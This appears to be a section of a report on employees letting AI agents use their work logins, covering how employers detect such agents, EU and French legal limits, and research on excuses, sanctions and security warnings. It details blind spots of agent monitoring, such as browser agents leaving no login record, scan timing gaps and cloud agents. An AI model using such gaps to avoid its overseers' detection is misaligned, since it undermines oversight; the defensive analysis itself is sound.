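When an agent types in a worker's password, Salesforce records only a login. Torii's *4 Ways to Monitor User Activity in Salesforce in 2026* advises administrators to scan the login history for odd hours and unknown IP addresses. The login history page shows the most recent 20,000 logins, which covers 20 working days in a company where 1,000 people sign in once a day. A download covers six months. An agent that signs in from its provider's servers may have an unfamiliar address, but so may a sales manager in a hotel, and most of the unfamiliar addresses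 an administrator checks will belong to travellers.

An agent in an open browser session may leave less than that, because it doesn't need to sign in. According to HUMAN Security's *ChatGPT Atlas*, the network traffic from Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, looks human, and Atlas identifies itself to websites as an ordinary browser. But the same page lists it as cryptographically verifiable, which suggests that a website could recognise it by checking. In July 2026, OpenAI's help pages stated that Atlas sent no records to the Compliance API, which business customers use to collect logs.

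Employers can follow approved agents that run in their own ChatGPT workspace far more easily than agents they haven't approved. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes exportable logs of each agent's runs, triggers and connections, with 99% of events available within half an hour.

Another problem with API keys is that many of the agents holding them do nothing for months. Pogorelec reports that Arrakis Security, a security company, examined thousands of its customers' agents. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 19% used keys or tokens that never expired. An employer that looks for unusual activity will not notice an idle agent, even though its key still works.

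### Looking for agents on the laptop

When the agent runs on the worker's own computer, the employer can look for the program. Microsoft Defender, a security product, searches Windows computers for a fixed list of agents, such as Claude Code and ChatGPT Desktop, and records which user has which agent on which device. The list doesn't include scripts that employees write themselves or have an AI write for them.

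*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes Agent Detector, a free Windows program meant to close this gap. It runs once an hour and reads records that Windows already keeps, including running programs, network connections, recent address lookups, installed software and settings files. It compares them with a catalogue of 39 AI tools and 184 entries for AI services' online addresses. To catch agents without a product name, it looks for a program that contacts a language model and also starts a shell, the program that runs typed commands.

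Both conditions matter because a program that contacts a model may be only a chatbot, and one that goes online and runs commands may be an ordinary software installer. Canale and Soulis call a harmless program that behaves exactly like an agent its "behavioural twin". Only the identity of the service it contacts distinguishes it from the agent. The detector never reads prompts or documents, and it notes that an API key is present without recording the key.

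Canale and Soulis tested the detector on a single workstation with 12 synthetic agents, three AI components (such as a script that queries a model but has no tools) and nine benign workloads, three of which were behavioural twins. Most of the agents were short scripts that sent harmless commands to a shell while contacting a real AI service every few seconds. These scripts used an invalid key, so no model answered. Canale and Soulis ran the full set five times with ordinary user rights and compared the detector with three simpler methods. In the table, an agent counts as caught if the method found it in at least three of the five runs.

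| Method | Agents caught, of 12 | Benign workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Names of known AI programs | 0 | 0 |
| Secure connection plus shell, common script runners only | 9 | 4 |
| Secure connection plus shell, any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Agent Detector also found all three AI components. In five further runs with administrator rights, it detected 11 of the 12 agents and again had no false positives.

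These scores overstate how well it works, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. They had corrected two of its rules after seeing it fail on the same tests, and every scan came within seconds of the agent starting, when the traces are freshest. It also caught two of the 12 agents in only three runs out of five. With so few agents, even a score of 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true detection rate of 74%. The test also shows that simple behavioural rules are a poor basis for accusing anyone, since they flagged all three twins and an ordinary software installation.

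The detector can identify some AI services for only a few minutes after a program looks up their address, and it detects a home-made agent only if a scan happens while the agent is running. It works only on Windows. It also ignores network connections from browsers, which Canale and Soulis leave to web filters. It could therefore report that the sales manager has an AI browser, but not that an agent is working in her open CRM session.

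### From one scan to the chance of a warning

Real agents often pause between steps. To measure how much this affects detection, Canale and Soulis scanned an agent 40 times at random moments over about seven minutes. The agent contacted its model every ten seconds and disconnected in between. The detector reported it in 15 of the 40 scans, or 38% (95% confidence interval 23% to 54%).

Several scans do much better than one. If each has a one in three chance of seeing the agent, and the scans are independent, the chance that at least one of eight sees it is

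1 − (2/3)⁸ = 1 − 0.039 = 0.961

Eight hourly scans fit into a working day, so an employer could announce that it catches 96% of agents within a day (88% and 99.8% at the ends of the confidence interval). Suppose the sales manager believes this and puts her chance of discovery at 0.96. With the other figures in the decision rule unchanged, the threat is worth 0.96 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 100, or 17.3 hours. That is nearly six times what the agent saves her, so she updates the records herself.

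She would be wrong to believe it, because the scans may not be independent. The detector missed this agent in all 15 scans across the five runs with administrator rights. If each scan had an independent one in three chance of catching the agent, 15 misses would happen about once in 440 attempts. The scans and the agent's calls both followed regular schedules, so the scans kept falling into the same gap between calls. An employer can fix this by scanning at random times. But random timing doesn't help if the detector always catches some kinds of agent and never catches others. If it catches a third of all agents at every scan and the rest at none, the average detection rate is still one in three, but eight scans catch only a third of the agents.

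The calculation also assumes that the agent is working during all eight scans. Suppose the sales manager's agent works for 20 minutes each Friday. An hourly scan has a one in three chance of falling within those minutes and, if it does, a one in three chance of detecting the agent, so the chance of detection is 1 in 9 each week. Over eight Fridays, the chance of detecting the agent at least once would be 61%.

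Even a correct alert shows only that a program under a worker's Windows account contacted a model and perhaps ran commands. It doesn't show whether the agent used a credential, or whose. The worker may have been summarising a public report. To show that she gave the agent her login, somebody would have to match the time of the alert with changes in the CRM and rule out that she was typing them herself. If the agent runs in a cloud service, there is nothing on the laptop to find.

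Her real chance of discovery is therefore several chances multiplied together. Suppose there is a 1 in 2 chance that her agent runs on the laptop, a 0.96 chance that the scans then catch it, and a 1 in 10 chance that somebody traces the alert to her CRM login. These numbers are invented, and the middle one is generous. Their product is 0.048, which cuts the threat from 17.3 hours to just under 0.9, almost exactly what it was before the company bought a detector. A perfect scanner would barely change this. Following up alerts would help more, but the company would have to trace more than a third of them to a login before the sales manager had reason to stop.

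If she clicks "allow" instead, the OAuth grant carries her name and the agent's. If an administrator reviews the list of grants weekly, she might put her chance of discovery at 0.8, which makes the threat worth 14.4 hours. Grants are the form of handover that an employer can most easily limit and revoke, but also the easiest to punish. A company that disciplines workers only for the handovers it can see may therefore push them from grants towards passwords. This prediction follows from the decision rule, and a survey or field study would have to confirm it.

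### Informing workers or blocking agents

Canale and Soulis designed their detector to inform workers. When it finds an unapproved agent, it opens a window on the worker's screen with the names of the tools, a link to the employer's AI policy and a contact address. The worker has to tick a box to close the window, which reappears at every scan as long as the agent remains.

They argue that most people who use unapproved agents mean well and may not know the policy. They also say that an employer that blocks what it can't see drives people to personal devices, where it sees even less, and point out that other software already does the blocking.

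Canale and Soulis do not discuss how the notice helps deterrence by showing the worker that her employer can see the agent. By contrast, Microsoft's guidance for its own laptop scans, which they quote, says that users "are not notified or affected". The notice might still stop deterring workers if nothing ever followed it, as happened with monitoring at the Portuguese software company, and an hourly window is easy to click away. Canale and Soulis tested the detection but not the notice, so there is no evidence yet on whether workers who see it remove their agents.

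Blocking doesn't depend on what the sales manager believes, but it works only if the employer can identify exactly what to block. Microsoft (2026) announced in May that employers would be able to block common ways of running OpenClaw, a personal agent that works on the user's own computer. Microsoft's documentation from that month listed no other agent that the feature could block, and the feature applied only to Windows devices that the employer manages. In November, Canale and Soulis still counted only one agent that it could block.

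Controls on OAuth grants are more developed. Google's *Monitor & restrict data access* says administrators can restrict high-risk permissions for services such as Gmail and Drive. According to Salesforce Ben, blocking a connected application in Salesforce ends all its active sessions and keeps users out of it until an administrator unblocks it.

It makes sense for employers to block access that workers have granted to an application, because the record names the application. The evidence about programs on laptops is uncertain, so there it makes sense to notify the worker instead. A mistaken notice takes a few seconds of her time, but a mistaken block can stop her work.

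### What the law allows

European law treats a detector on employees' laptops as a monitoring device. Canale and Soulis describe the EU and French rules, which are among the strictest.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, an employer needs a legal basis for collecting data about its staff. For a private company, this will usually be its legitimate interest in keeping its systems secure. It may collect only what that purpose requires, and it must tell employees what it collects. If the monitoring is likely to create a high risk to employees' rights, the employer must first assess whether it is necessary and proportionate. Canale and Soulis advise employers to assume that an hourly scan of every laptop needs such an assessment. Their detector reads no content, but its hourly findings form a timeline of when each person works with an agent.

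The employer can't avoid these duties by asking for consent, because an employee is rarely free to refuse. When the sales manager ticks the box in the notice, she confirms only that the company has told her about the monitoring, not that she agrees to it.

French labour law also bars employers from collecting personal information about employees through a device they have not told them about beforehand. A company with at least 50 employees must inform and consult its works council, the elected body that represents staff, before it introduces a means of monitoring them. Any restriction on employees' rights must suit the nature of the job and be proportionate to the restriction's aim. The French data protection authority generally regards permanent surveillance as excessive and expects employers to check that no less intrusive method would work.

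The ban on secret monitoring barely weakens deterrence, since monitoring deters only workers who know about it. The requirement that monitoring be proportionate is a bigger obstacle. To prove that an agent used the sales manager's login, the company might want to read her prompts or record her screen, the measures it would find hardest to justify. The law therefore most restricts the weakest part of the calculation, the step from an alert to proof that a worker handed over a login.

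The French Labour Code gives an employer two months from the day it learns of a fault to begin disciplinary proceedings, so a company can't collect alerts for a year and then act on the oldest. The company would also want to show that she knew the policy. The tick in the notice helps, but Canale and Soulis warn that any program running under her account could write the same record, so it doesn't prove that she read the text. The CRM log doesn't prove who made the changes either, so the company may have to rely on her admission.

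## How do employees justify breaking a security rule, and can the excuses be answered?

If a company asks the sales manager whether an agent has been using her login, she will probably give an excuse along with her answer. According to neutralization theory, that excuse had already eased her guilt enough for her to break a rule she accepts.

The sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza proposed neutralization theory in 1957 to explain juvenile delinquency. They thought most young offenders shared society's view of right and wrong but suspended it for a while to break the law. Matza later called this temporary release "drift". Trinkle, Warkentin and colleagues (2021), in *High-Risk Deviant Decisions*, stress that the offender accepts the norm and then justifies an exception.

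The theory therefore applies only to people who would otherwise feel guilty about breaking a rule. Someone who thinks the rule is nonsense, or has never heard of it, has no guilt to remove. The sales manager fits the theory if she agrees that staff shouldn't share passwords but thinks this Friday is an exception.

The decision rule from deterrence theory leaves guilt out, but it is easy to add. Let G be the guilt she expects to feel, measured in the hours of extra work she would do to avoid it. She then breaks the rule when

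B > D × P × δ × S + G

In the earlier example, the agent saves her three hours and the threat of a written warning is worth 0.9 hours. If her guilt, G, is worth four hours, the guilt and the threat add up to 4.9 hours, so she updates the records herself. An excuse that removes three quarters of her guilt cuts the total to 1.9 hours, so she gives the agent her login even though the threat hasn't changed. The excuse may also reduce P, the chance of punishment after discovery, if she expects her boss to accept it.

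### Six common excuses

Sykes and Matza described five excuses, which they called techniques of neutralization. Siponen and Vance (2010), in *Neutralization*, brought the theory into research on security policy with a list of six. They left out denial of the victim (the claim that the victim deserved it) and added two excuses from later work in criminology, the defence of necessity and the metaphor of the ledger. The sales manager's lines in the table are invented.

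| Excuse | What the person claims | What the sales manager might say |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | The act was outside her control | "Nobody told me the rule covers AI agents." |
| Denial of injury | Nobody gets hurt | "It only changes call notes, and I check them afterwards." |
| Defence of necessity | She had no real choice | "The records are due tonight, and IT takes weeks." |
| Condemning the condemners | Those who make or enforce the rule are at fault | "IT wrote that policy without asking anyone in sales." |
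| Appeal to higher loyalties | She acted for someone or something more important | "My customers need their calls returned on time." |
| Metaphor of the ledger | Her good record outweighs one breach | "I've followed every other rule here for six years." |

People use these excuses for very different acts. Sykes and Matza wrote about car thieves who said they were only borrowing the car. Deer poachers have told researchers that their families were hungry, or that the game wardens hunted illegally too. Trinkle and colleagues describe a case from hospital research that is closer to the sales manager's. A patient needs a 10 mg dose, but the pharmacy has sent two 5 mg doses, so the barcodes on the medicine don't match the one on the patient's wrist. Reporting the error takes time, so the nurse skips the check and gives the right dose.

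The nurse's reason is a good one, and the IT department may really take weeks. Under the theory, a reason is a neutralization if it lets someone who accepts the rule break it with a clear conscience, even if the reason is true.

### What Siponen and Vance found

Siponen and Vance began by asking 111 security experts and managers in Finnish organisations which policy violations were most common and serious. Of the 54 who replied, 24 named failing to lock or log out of a computer, 17 named writing passwords down in visible places, and 14 named sharing passwords with colleagues or friends.

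They then wrote three short scenarios and gave them to employees in Finland. In one, a manager named Pekka copies the customer database to an unencrypted USB drive so that he can finish a sales report while travelling. In another, Seija leaves her computer logged in for colleagues because her own manager told her to. In the third, Hannu is on a business trip when a co-worker needs a file from his computer, so he shares his password, which the company forbids. All three expect to save the company time. Hannu's situation would be much like the sales manager's if the co-worker were an AI agent.

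Respondents estimated the chance that they would do what the character did. They also said how much they agreed with statements expressing each excuse, and how likely and how troublesome various sanctions would be. The table shortens the statements and gives the correlations with the intention to break the rule.

| What the questions measured | Example | Correlation with intention |
|---|---|---|
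| Appeal to higher loyalties | Breaking the policy is all right to get a job done | 0.66 |
| Defence of necessity | It is all right under a tight deadline | 0.57 |
| Metaphor of the ledger | My hard work makes up for an occasional violation | 0.55 |
| Denial of injury | It is OK if no harm is done | 0.53 |
| Condemning the condemners | It is less wrong if the policy takes too much time | 0.45 |
| Denial of responsibility | It is OK if you aren't sure what the policy is | 0.34 |
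| Informal sanctions | Losing the respect of co-workers | −0.30 |
| Formal sanctions | Receiving a formal reprimand | −0.28 |

Every excuse correlates more strongly with the intention to break a rule than either kind of sanction does. Based on the squared correlations, agreement that getting the job done justifies a violation accounts for 44% of the differences in intention, compared with 8% for formal sanctions. A conscientious employee would also find this excuse, which is at the top of the table, the easiest to use because it presents the violation as a service to the company.

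Sanctions lost their significance once Siponen and Vance added excuses to the statistical model, and the published correlations show how this can happen. People who expected formal sanctions were less likely to accept the excuse about getting the job done (a correlation of −0.34), so the two measures partly carry the same information. With only these two predictors in a regression, the standardised coefficient for formal sanctions is

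(−0.28 − 0.66 × (−0.34)) / (1 − 0.34²) = −0.06

Among employees who accept the excuse equally, the expected sanction makes almost no difference to what they say they would do. Siponen and Vance's model combined all six excuses, so its coefficients differ from those here, but the sanctions lost their effect for the same reason.

### Why sanctions may still matter

The survey is weak evidence that employers should stop threatening people, because its measure of sanctions left out the chance of detection. Two of the three questions on the likelihood of formal sanctions asked what would happen if management learned of the violation. The third asked how likely a sanction was if the employee broke the policy, but Siponen and Vance dropped it to improve the statistical quality of the measure. In the terms of the decision rule, they measured P and S but not D. An employee who was certain that nobody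 would ever notice could still have answered that a reprimand was bound to follow once management knew. We can therefore learn little from the survey about what happens when an employer gets better at detecting violations.

The scenarios also reduced the differences between respondents. Pekka and Seija both know that their company recently reprimanded someone for the same violation, so everyone who read about them had already been reminded of the penalty.

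A threat might also work by making excuses harder to believe. If the company dismisses a colleague for giving an agent her login, the sales manager may find it harder to tell herself that nobody minds. A model that compares only people with equally strong excuses would then leave out part of the threat's effect. It could also be that people who already want to break a rule persuade themselves that it is acceptable and that nothing will happen to them. Siponen and Vance collected all the answers at one time, so their data can't distinguish between these possibilities.

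Another, simpler explanation for the high correlations for excuses is that the survey questions overlap in meaning. Respondents say how likely they are to share a password, as Hannu did, to help a colleague and save the company time. They also say whether they agree that breaking the policy is all right to get a job done. Anyone who says they would share the password will find it awkward to disagree. Siponen and Vance checked whether answering everything in one questionnaire had inflated the correlations and found no sign of a serious problem. But such checks detect a general habit of answering in a certain way, and can't show that two questions differ enough in meaning.

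The survey also measured only intentions, not whether the respondents shared their passwords.

### The same test in 48 countries

*Effects of Sanctions, Moral Beliefs, and Neutralization on Information Security Policy Violations* (Vance, Siponen and Straub, 2020) repeated the approach with 615 employees of one multinational company in 48 countries. The company posted an invitation on its internal websites, where an estimated 5,000 people saw it, and offered a prize draw. Each respondent read one of six scenarios that the researchers wrote with the company's security manager. Sharing a password ranked third for intention to break the rule, behind reading confidential documents and using unencrypted storage devices.

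Excuses again predicted intention to break the rules, with a coefficient of 0.20, while formal and informal sanctions were not significant. The coefficient can't be compared with the much larger correlations in the Finnish survey, because it comes from a model that includes several other influences. The strongest of these was the belief that the act was morally wrong, at −0.47, while shame had a coefficient of −0.12.

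Vance and colleagues added these influences to their model in stages. Sanctions raised the share of differences in intention that the model explained by 5 percentage points, to 13%. Excuses then added 9 points and moral beliefs another 14, for a total of 36%. Any explanation that two influences share is credited to the one added first, so sanctions had an advantage over excuses and still contributed less. Their contribution was statistically significant, which is some evidence that they matter a little.

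Vance and colleagues also asked about cultural values. Informal sanctions were associated with lower intentions to break the rules among people who put the group before the individual, but not among others. The effects of excuses and moral beliefs did not vary significantly with any of the three values they examined, so the effect of excuses is probably not specific to Finland. It may still be specific to this employer. Most people who saw the invitation did not respond, and Vance and colleagues put the response rate at 12% or more, perhaps as high as 20%.

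If excuses work by removing guilt, as the theory holds, they should matter most to employees who think the violation is wrong, because the others have little guilt to remove. Vance and colleagues treated moral beliefs and excuses as separate influences and did not report whether one changed the effect of the other.

### When the penalty can end a career

A written warning is easy to ignore, so Trinkle and colleagues tested whether excuses still matter when the penalty is extreme. They recruited accounting students who had learned in class that they could lose their professional licence for falsifying audit papers. In the scenario, an auditor finds weaknesses in a client's accounting system, and a supervisor tells the auditor to play them down or remove them from the record. They analysed 304 responses from 104 students, who each read up to three versions of the scenario.

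Unlike the two surveys, this was an experiment. Trinkle and colleagues randomly varied whether the auditor believed that discovery was likely, that the punishment would be severe, and that one of five excuses applied. Students rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to alter the papers and how likely another auditor would be to do so, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

| What the auditor in the story believed | Change in likelihood of altering the papers |
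|---|---|
| Discovery likely and punishment severe | −1.06 |
| Discovery unlikely, punishment severe | −0.54 |
| Discovery likely, punishment minimal | −0.41 |
| The supervisor is responsible | +0.36 |

The baseline for the first three rows is a case in which discovery was unlikely and punishment minimal. Denial of responsibility was the only excuse with a significant effect. When Trinkle and colleagues analysed only what students said they would do themselves, that effect was no longer significant, but the effects of sanctions still were.

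This is nearly the reverse of the Finnish result, which Trinkle and colleagues attribute to penalties that were too mild to deter employees and easy to explain away. They conclude that people may still deny responsibility when a penalty could end their career, but that severe and certain punishment makes them less willing to break the rules. If so, the sales manager, who faces a written warning, is closer to the Finnish employees than to the auditors. But the difference in study design may explain as much as the difference in penalties. Colleagues in one company have the same rules and probably hold fairly similar beliefs about punishment, so a survey of them captures little variation. The experiment varied those beliefs from one extreme to the other. It also gave students an excuse in a single sentence, which may be less convincing than one they had thought of themselves.

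The results also show little sign that students multiplied the chance of detection by the severity of the penalty, as in the decision rule. If they had, the two together should have had a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, but the combined effect was −1.06 and the sum is −0.95. Students may have reacted to each piece of bad news separately.

Denial of responsibility had an obvious basis in this story because a supervisor had given the order. The sales manager would have the same basis if her boss told her to get the records done and not to bother him with how. That instruction might do more harm than any excuse she invents, and a policy aimed only at staff would not address it.

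### Doubts about the theory

For her master's thesis, *Neutralisoimistekniikat organisaation tietoturvakontekstissa*, the Finnish researcher Tiina Vestman (2017) interviewed employees about why they break everyday security rules, such as changing passwords regularly, choosing strong ones and not opening suspicious emails. She found that the central assumptions of neutralization theory do not necessarily hold for information security.

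Vestman goes further in her doctoral thesis, *Kriittinen analyysi neutralisoimisteorian soveltamisesta tietojärjestelmätieteessä* (2020), arguing that earlier studies never applied those assumptions, so nobody can be sure that the theory explains security behaviour at all. Her interviews supported the claim that employees don't necessarily use these techniques to justify breaches. Siponen supervised both theses, so the criticism comes from within the group that introduced the theory to the field.

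The questionnaire items support her objection. Someone who agrees that it is "OK" to break a policy when no harm is done may feel bound by the rule and use the excuse to avoid guilt, which is neutralization. But they could equally never have taken the rule seriously. Plenty of people probably feel little guilt about a weak password.

Interviews have weaknesses too. People don't always recognise their excuses as excuses, and because interviews take place after the event, it's unclear whether the sales manager thinks of her excuse before she gives the agent her login or only when someone asks. Trinkle and colleagues cite a review of criminology research that favours a middle position, in which excuses help to explain why people continue offending rather than why they start. She might hand over her login the first time without much thought, feel uneasy, and then settle on a reason that makes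 her comfortable doing it every Friday.

An employer can act without settling this dispute. Whether the sales manager is easing her guilt or sincerely thinks the rule is silly, she holds a belief that makes handing over her login seem acceptable, and an argument might change it. If she accepts the rule, the trainer only has to show that her case doesn't justify an exception, but if she doesn't, the trainer has to persuade her that the rule is worth having.

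### Messages that argue with the excuse

Barlow, Warkentin and colleagues (2013), in *Don't make excuses! Discouraging neutralization to reduce IT policy violation*, compared messages that argued against excuses with messages about sanctions. They used varied scenarios about password policies and focused on three excuses, namely denial of injury, the defence of necessity and the metaphor of the ledger. The two kinds of message were equally effective at reducing the intention to break the policy. They also expected negative wording to be more persuasive than positive wording, but they found no difference.

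Messages arguing against excuses worked only as well as messages about sanctions. We might have expected them to work better, since the Finnish survey implied that excuses had far more influence than sanctions. One possible reason is that a paragraph of text can remind people of a penalty more easily than it can talk them out of a belief. Arguing against excuses is still useful to an employer that worries about goodwill, because explaining why an excuse fails is less hostile than threatening dismissal.

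*Don't Even Think About It!* (Barlow, Warkentin and colleagues, 2018), a later experiment, left out sanctions and compared three kinds of persuasion. Full-time working adults from a survey panel read a training message, then a scenario, and said whether they would comply. Messages that argued against excuses strongly reduced the intention to break the rule. Explaining why the policy was important had a weak effect, and telling people that other employees would not break it had none.

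When the scenario suggested an excuse to the reader, only the message against excuses worked. The sales manager is in a similar position, because she decides late on a Friday with several excuses available. A general explanation of why passwords are important may sound convincing in a training session but not help when she thinks "just this once". However, participants in the experiment read the scenario straight after the message, whereas she may be deciding months after her training.

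### A field experiment on passwords

Siponen, Puhakainen and Vance (2020), in *Can Individuals' Neutralization Techniques Be Overcome?*, studied the idea in a workplace, the regional office of a multinational energy company in the United Arab Emirates. The IT staff there said passwords were not a problem because software rejected weak ones. But interviews suggested that employees used their own or their children's names with small changes, or the same password for several systems, and the software couldn't detect either habit. Most knew a password policy existed but couldn't remember what it required.

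Of the 98 employees, 87 attended a 90-minute training session with the same instructor. They all learned about the policy, discussed the traits of their own passwords in small groups, and learned a memory trick for creating passwords that are hard to guess but easy to remember. For 66 of them, the instructor also explained why each of the common excuses fails. The other 21 were the control group.

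The training was based on cognitive dissonance, a theory the psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957. Festinger held that people dislike noticing a conflict between their beliefs and behaviour, and that they change one or the other to end the discomfort. The instructor tried to create that conflict. For example, someone who said she had no time for complicated passwords saw how quickly the memory trick produced one.

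Everyone filled in the same questionnaire before and after the session. Siponen and colleagues adjusted for the first set of answers and compared the groups using eta squared, the share of the variation between people that is associated with receiving the extra training. By convention, 0.01 is a small effect, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large.

| Outcome | Eta squared | Significant, according to the paper |
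|---|---|---|
| Intention to use strong passwords | 0.096 | Yes |
| Denial of injury | 0.086 | Yes |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | 0.062 | Yes |
| Defence of necessity | 0.057 | Yes |
| Condemning the condemners | 0.053 | Yes |
| Denial of responsibility | 0.040 | Yes |
| Relative acceptability ("others are worse") | 0.036 | No |
| Defence by comparison ("I could do worse things") | 0.005 | No |
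| Entitlement ("I may choose any password I like") | 0.001 | No |

Employees who heard the arguments against excuses accepted five of the eight less readily than the control group did, and were more willing to use strong passwords. The result for denial of responsibility is less certain than the table suggests, because with about 80 people the reported test statistic gives a two-sided p-value of roughly 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff. The study was so small that it may also have missed real effects in the bottom three rows. Siponen and colleagues did not test the metaphor of the ledger.

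The researchers wanted to assign employees to the groups at random, but too many had meetings, so employees chose sessions that fit their schedules. This is probably not a serious flaw, because nobody at the company knew which sessions included the extra material and the groups gave similar answers beforehand. A bigger problem is that the extra material also demonstrated the damage a weak password could do to the company and its employees. Fear of those consequences may have caused some of the effect that the researchers attribute to the arguments.

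Three weeks later, Siponen and colleagues sent the questionnaire again to the employees who had received the extra training. Those who replied still accepted most of the excuses less than the group had before the session, and still reported a stronger intention to use good passwords. The improvement had not declined significantly since the day of the training, but only 20 people replied, too few to rule out a fair amount of fading. They may also have been the ones who took the training most seriously. The control group did not receive the follow-up, so we can't tell how much of the lasting improvement came from the arguments against excuses and how much from the password lesson that everyone attended.

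Employees reported that they were using stronger passwords, but nobody inspected the passwords, and the employees had just spent 90 minutes learning which answer the company preferred. The questionnaires were anonymous, which should have reduced the pressure to give that answer but not removed it.

### Answering the sales manager

An employer could adapt most of these arguments to AI agents. It could answer denial of injury by showing the sales manager everything her login opens and how much of it an agent could export in a minute. Denial of responsibility is weaker once the policy names AI agents and her boss has told the team about it. A trainer could answer an appeal to higher loyalties by saying that the customers she wants to call back also expect her to protect their details. Nobody has yet tested the adapted arguments on people who use agents.

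The defence of necessity is harder to answer. In the password experiment, the instructor could tell employees that they had time for strong passwords because he had a quick method to teach them. The sales manager's excuse is that the records are due tonight and the IT department takes weeks. If that is true, she knows that a trainer who tells her she has a choice is asking her to spend three hours on data entry. Before the employer could honestly tell her that she doesn't need to share her login, it would have to shorten the wait or offer her another way to get the records done.

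## Do warnings and security training change what employees do?

If a trainer warns the sales manager about giving an agent her login but can't offer another way to finish her records, she may stop thinking about the danger. Protection motivation theory explains why. The psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed it in 1975 to account for how people respond to fear appeals, which are messages that describe a danger and recommend a way to avoid it. In 1983 he extended it to other ways of learning about a threat, such as seeing what happens to other people.

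Protection motivation theory is one of the most commonly used theories in research on security behaviour, according to *Protection Motivation Theory in Information Systems Security Research* (Haag, Siponen and Liu, 2021). The theory holds that people who learn of a threat make two judgements, each with three parts. They assess carrying on with the risky act (threat appraisal) and switching to the safe one (coping appraisal).

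| Judgement | Part | The sales manager's question | Effect on her wish to act safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat appraisal | Severity | How bad would it be if someone stole the customer list? | Strengthens it |
| Threat appraisal | Vulnerability | How likely is that if I keep using my own login? | Strengthens it |
| Threat appraisal | Rewards of the risky act | How much of my Friday does the agent save? | Weakens it |
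| Coping appraisal | Response efficacy | Would the safe method really prevent a theft? | Strengthens it |
| Coping appraisal | Self-efficacy | Can I manage the safe method? | Strengthens it |
| Coping appraisal | Response cost | How much time and trouble would it take? | Weakens it |

Severity here means the harm from an attack, whereas in deterrence theory it means the harshness of the employer's penalty.

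Threat appraisal comes first, because people need to feel some concern before they consider how to respond. If the sales manager has never imagined anyone stealing the customer list, she won't ask how to prevent it. Once she is concerned, she will want to act safely if the danger outweighs her three free hours and the safe method seems worth the effort. Fear affects her motivation only indirectly, by making the harm seem more severe. Rogers thought people's stated intentions were the best measure of protection motivation, so research on the theory often measures intentions.

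### When a warning leads to denial

Suppose a warning convinces the sales manager that a theft is likely and would be terrible, but she sees no way to prevent it. According to the theory, she may feel helpless, and a more frightening warning could then make her more likely to keep taking the risk. Psychologists call this a boomerang effect.

Since she can't remove the danger, she tries to get rid of the fear. She might stop reading the security emails (avoidance) or tell herself that no criminal would want her contact notes (denial). She could also assume that the agent's maker has taken care of security (wishful thinking), or decide that every customer list leaks eventually (fatalism). Some of these thoughts resemble the excuses in neutralization theory, but they relieve fear rather than guilt.

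Experiments support part of this account. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) combined 158 comparisons, involving 19,736 people, between a fear appeal and a weaker one, a different kind of message or no message. Fear appeals influenced intentions and behaviour more when they told people that the recommended act works, but telling people that they were capable of doing it made no difference.

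They also summarise earlier meta-analyses, whose results are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people normally differ from each other. Sheeran and colleagues (2014) looked at attempts to make people take a risk more seriously. Those that also convinced people that the safe action works changed intentions and behaviour by 0.38 standard deviations more than those that didn't. When people also became more confident that they could take the safe action, the advantage was 0.98. The figures come from eight and seven comparisons respectively, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

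The evidence that fear appeals backfire is weaker. Most of the earlier meta-analyses found that fear appeals moved people in the intended direction on average, by 0.08 to 0.52 standard deviations. One that looked only at behaviour found an effect of 0.11, which could be due to chance. Bigsby and Albarracín found no reliable difference even when a fear appeal cast doubt on the recommended act. So a frightening email with no practical advice will probably have little effect on most staff, though it may push a few into denial.

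### Two warnings for the sales manager

An employer could send this warning, which only frightens:

> Criminals are targeting companies whose staff use AI agents. An agent with your login can copy our entire customer list in a minute. One theft could expose thousands of people to fraud. Never give an AI agent your password.

Or it could add a second paragraph:

> You can let an agent update your records by choosing "Connect agent" in the CRM's settings, which takes two minutes. The agent can edit contact notes but can't export or delete anything, and you can switch it off whenever you like.

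The two versions make a theft seem equally severe and equally likely. In the first, the sales manager's only safe option is to update the records herself. That would certainly keep her login away from the agent, and she is able to do it, but it takes her three hours every Friday. The theory predicts that she will worry but keep letting the agent use her login. If she can't finish the records by hand before the deadline, she is close to the helplessness that leads to denial.

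The longer version changes all three parts of her coping appraisal. She learns why the safe method works and how to use it, and following the rule now takes her two minutes instead of three hours. It also removes the reward for breaking the rule, because the agent saves her the same three hours either way. If Bigsby and Albarracín's result applies here, the most persuasive sentence is the one about what the agent can't do, rather than the assurance that connecting it takes two minutes.

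This works only if the button actually connects the agent. If "Connect agent" opens a request form that the IT department takes three weeks to answer, she learns that the recommended method is useless to her, and she may not believe the next warning. The longer warning also comes with a new tool, so a company that compared the two versions couldn't tell whether the wording had mattered. It would need a third group that was told about the button but not about the criminals.

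Even a well-written warning can look like a scam. Criminals also send urgent emails telling people to change their settings, so cautious employees may ignore a genuine warning, according to Haag and colleagues. In one experiment they describe, 1,402 of 1,800 students didn't respond to a made-up security warning that urged them to install a program. Some may have been careless, but refusing to install unknown software is sensible. The sales manager is more likely to trust a notice inside the CRM, or her boss explaining the button at a team meeting.

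### Which judgement predicts more

Mou, Cohen and colleagues (2022) combined 92 studies in *A Test of Protection Motivation Theory in the Information Security Literature*. They found support for three of the theory's five predictors of the intention to act securely: severity, response efficacy and self-efficacy. Support for vulnerability was mixed, and there was none for response cost. Response efficacy and self-efficacy, both part of coping appraisal, had the largest average effects on security behaviour.

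*Examining the Differential Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Information Security Management* (Lowry, Moody and colleagues, 2023) compared six versions of the theory using 383 studies from 341 articles. It also found that people's belief that the safe act works and that they can do it predicted protection motivation better than their perception of the threat did. The two meta-analyses probably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, both suggest that an employer should devote more of a warning to the solution than to the danger.

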